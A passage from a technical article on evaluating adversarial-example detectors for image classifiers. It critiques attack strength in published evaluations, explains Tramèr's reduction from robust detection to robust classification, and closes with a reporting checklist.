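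The test attack was hardly stronger than the training attack. Both used orthogonal PGD with 100 steps of 0.03. Selective PGD was not used in training, but its success rates stayed within three percentage points of those of orthogonal PGD, both before and after fine-tuning. In Bryniarski and colleagues' tests, the two methods sometimes differed by more than 40 points. Selective PGD therefore seems to have added little independent evidence here.

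Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is complete, and compare the final attack to evaluating a model on test data. By that standard, rerunning the training attack isn't enough. It shows that the detector learned to resist that attack on new images, but a different loss or a better optimizer might still defeat the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did better, training on 7-step attacks and testing with 80 steps and several methods.

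Other results suggest that the attacks on RADAR were too weak:

- Success generally rises as the budget shrinks. With orthogonal PGD, SR@5 reaches 17% at some budgets on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but it is at most 5% at 16/255. Since the larger budget includes every image allowed by a smaller one, the attack at 16/255 must have missed at least 12% of the images for one of the detectors.
- The attacker's loss stops improving after a few steps and stays far higher than before fine-tuning. Lapid and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. It is also what an evaluator would see if the gradients had become misleading.
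- One CIFAR-10 detector, based on the VGG-16 architecture, held selective and orthogonal PGD to about 40% even before fine-tuning. Four of the other five allowed at least 96%. Nothing in its training explains such resistance, so the attack may already have been struggling.

The falling success rate is the clearest of these. Restarting the attack at 16/255 from the images that succeeded at smaller budgets would recover the missed successes. Feature matching and a gradient-free attack on both networks would test for misleading gradients. Nobody appears to have independently confirmed RADAR's robustness or broken it, though a re-evaluation may exist.

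### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

A reader can also judge a claim by what it would imply, without examining the attack. Tramèr proved that any detector robust at distance $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that is equally robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. The classifier never rejects an input, but it is far too slow to use.

Let $D$ be a system with a detector, which returns either a class or "reject". As before, it is robust on an image $x$ if it accepts and correctly labels $x$, and accepts no misclassified image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The new classifier receives an image $\hat x$, which an attacker may have moved up to $\varepsilon/2$ from $x$, and does the following:

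1. Run $D$ on $\hat x$. If $D$ accepts the image, return its label.
2. If $D$ rejects it, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $D$ accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random class.

Suppose that $D$ is robust on $x$. If $D$ accepts $\hat x$, the label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If $D$ rejects $\hat x$, the search must find something, because the clean image $x$ is itself within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $D$ accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ instead, but

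$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$

so $D$ must label $x'$ correctly if it accepts it. The classifier therefore gives the right answer in every case. It can fail only on images where the detector isn't robust, so its robust accuracy at $\varepsilon/2$ is at least as high as the detector's at $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the budget is 8 on the 0 to 255 scale and a pixel has the value 100. The attacker can raise it to at most 104, and the search can then move it to between 100 and 108, which is still within the range where the detector is supposed to be reliable. The same reasoning appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

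The classifier is impractical because it has to search for an accepted image, whereas the proof requires only that one exists. An image has thousands of pixel values, and no efficient method is guaranteed to find an accepted image when the detector is a neural network.

Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$, a detector can reject any image that has a differently classified image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ and the detector accepts the result. The halfway point is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both images. It has the same label as $x$ because the classifier is robust at $x$, and the same label as the accepted image because the detector would otherwise have rejected that image. The accepted label is therefore correct. This detector also needs an impractical search, and it rejects clean images on which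 the classifier isn't robust.

### Using the result as a plausibility check

By the theorem, a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, though the classifier may need much more computing time. The detector claim may sound less surprising than the classifier claim it implies. The best classifier that Tramèr cites for 4/255, trained without extra data, had about 79% robust accuracy. He examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 of the claims implied classifiers far better than the best known at the time. None of the 14 papers mentioned this implication, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

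The check needs robust accuracy by Tramèr's rule, which counts rejected clean images as errors. Applied to the CIFAR-10 results above, it gives:

| Result | Implied classifier |
|---|---|
| *A Few Large Shifts*, PGD that ignores the detector | about 88% at 4/255 |
| *A Few Large Shifts*, adaptive attack with λ = 1 | at most 19% at 4/255 |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far, adaptive PGD | at most 42% at 4/255 |
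| Lapid and colleagues, VGG-13 detector | about 89% at 8/255 |

The 88% figure for the layer-inconsistency detector would have been a warning, which the adaptive attack then confirmed. The adaptive-attack results in the second and third rows give no such warning. The result for Lapid and colleagues' detector does, because it implies a classifier that is more accurate under attack at 8/255 than the best one cited was at half that budget. That accuracy is the clean accuracy of 94.2%, less the 5% false positives and an attack success rate that rounds to zero. The implied accuracy and the success rates that fall as the budget grows are together a strong reason to want a better attack before believing the claim.

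The check can also show that a needed number is missing. *A Few Large Shifts* pairs its detector with an adversarially trained classifier and reports at least 93.3% robust accuracy on correctly classified images, at 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. The implied robust accuracy at 4/255 depends on the classifier's clean accuracy, which the results table doesn't give. If the classifier gets 85% of clean images right, the implied robust accuracy is between 74% and 79%, close to that of the best classifier cited. If it gets 90% right, the range is 79% to 84%, which would be more surprising.

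The implied classifier is so slow that nobody has built anything like it, which may make it unfair to compare it with practical classifiers. Tramèr replies that researchers know of no way to turn extra computation of this kind into robustness. The evidence suggests that a shortage of training data is the main limit, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on what researchers currently know and isn't part of the proof, so a claim that fails the check could still be a breakthrough.

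The theorem doesn't rule out a detector at 8/255 that is more robust than any classifier at 8/255, since it compares the detector with classifiers at 4/255. It also doesn't account for the computation that either one needs, so a practical robust detector may still be easier to build than a practical robust classifier. And it applies only to systems that judge one image at a time, so it doesn't limit a batch test such as USAD.

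### A short reporting checklist

A paper that claims robustness to adaptive attacks should do the following:

- State the attacker's knowledge and the budget, and whether the detector judges single images or batches.
- Print the whole loss, and attack every detector in a comparison through its own score.
- Widen the range of λ until the attack gets weaker at both ends.
- Give the steps, step size and restarts for each budget, and say what changes between repeated runs.
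- Try several wrong classes for each image, and all of them if there are only a few.
- Set the threshold on separate clean images, and measure the false positive rate on others.
- Report how many attacked images fool the classifier, how many pass the detector, and how many do both.
- Pool the attacks image by image, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. If two attacks each break 50 of 100 images and 30 of these are the same, the defense has failed on 70.
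- Count an image broken at a small budget as broken at every larger one.
- Include a gradient-free attack that also queries the detector's score.
- If the detector trained on adaptive attacks, test it with longer attacks and with different ones, designed after training has finished.
- Convert the main result to robust accuracy by Tramèr's rule, and compare it with the best known classifier at half the budget.
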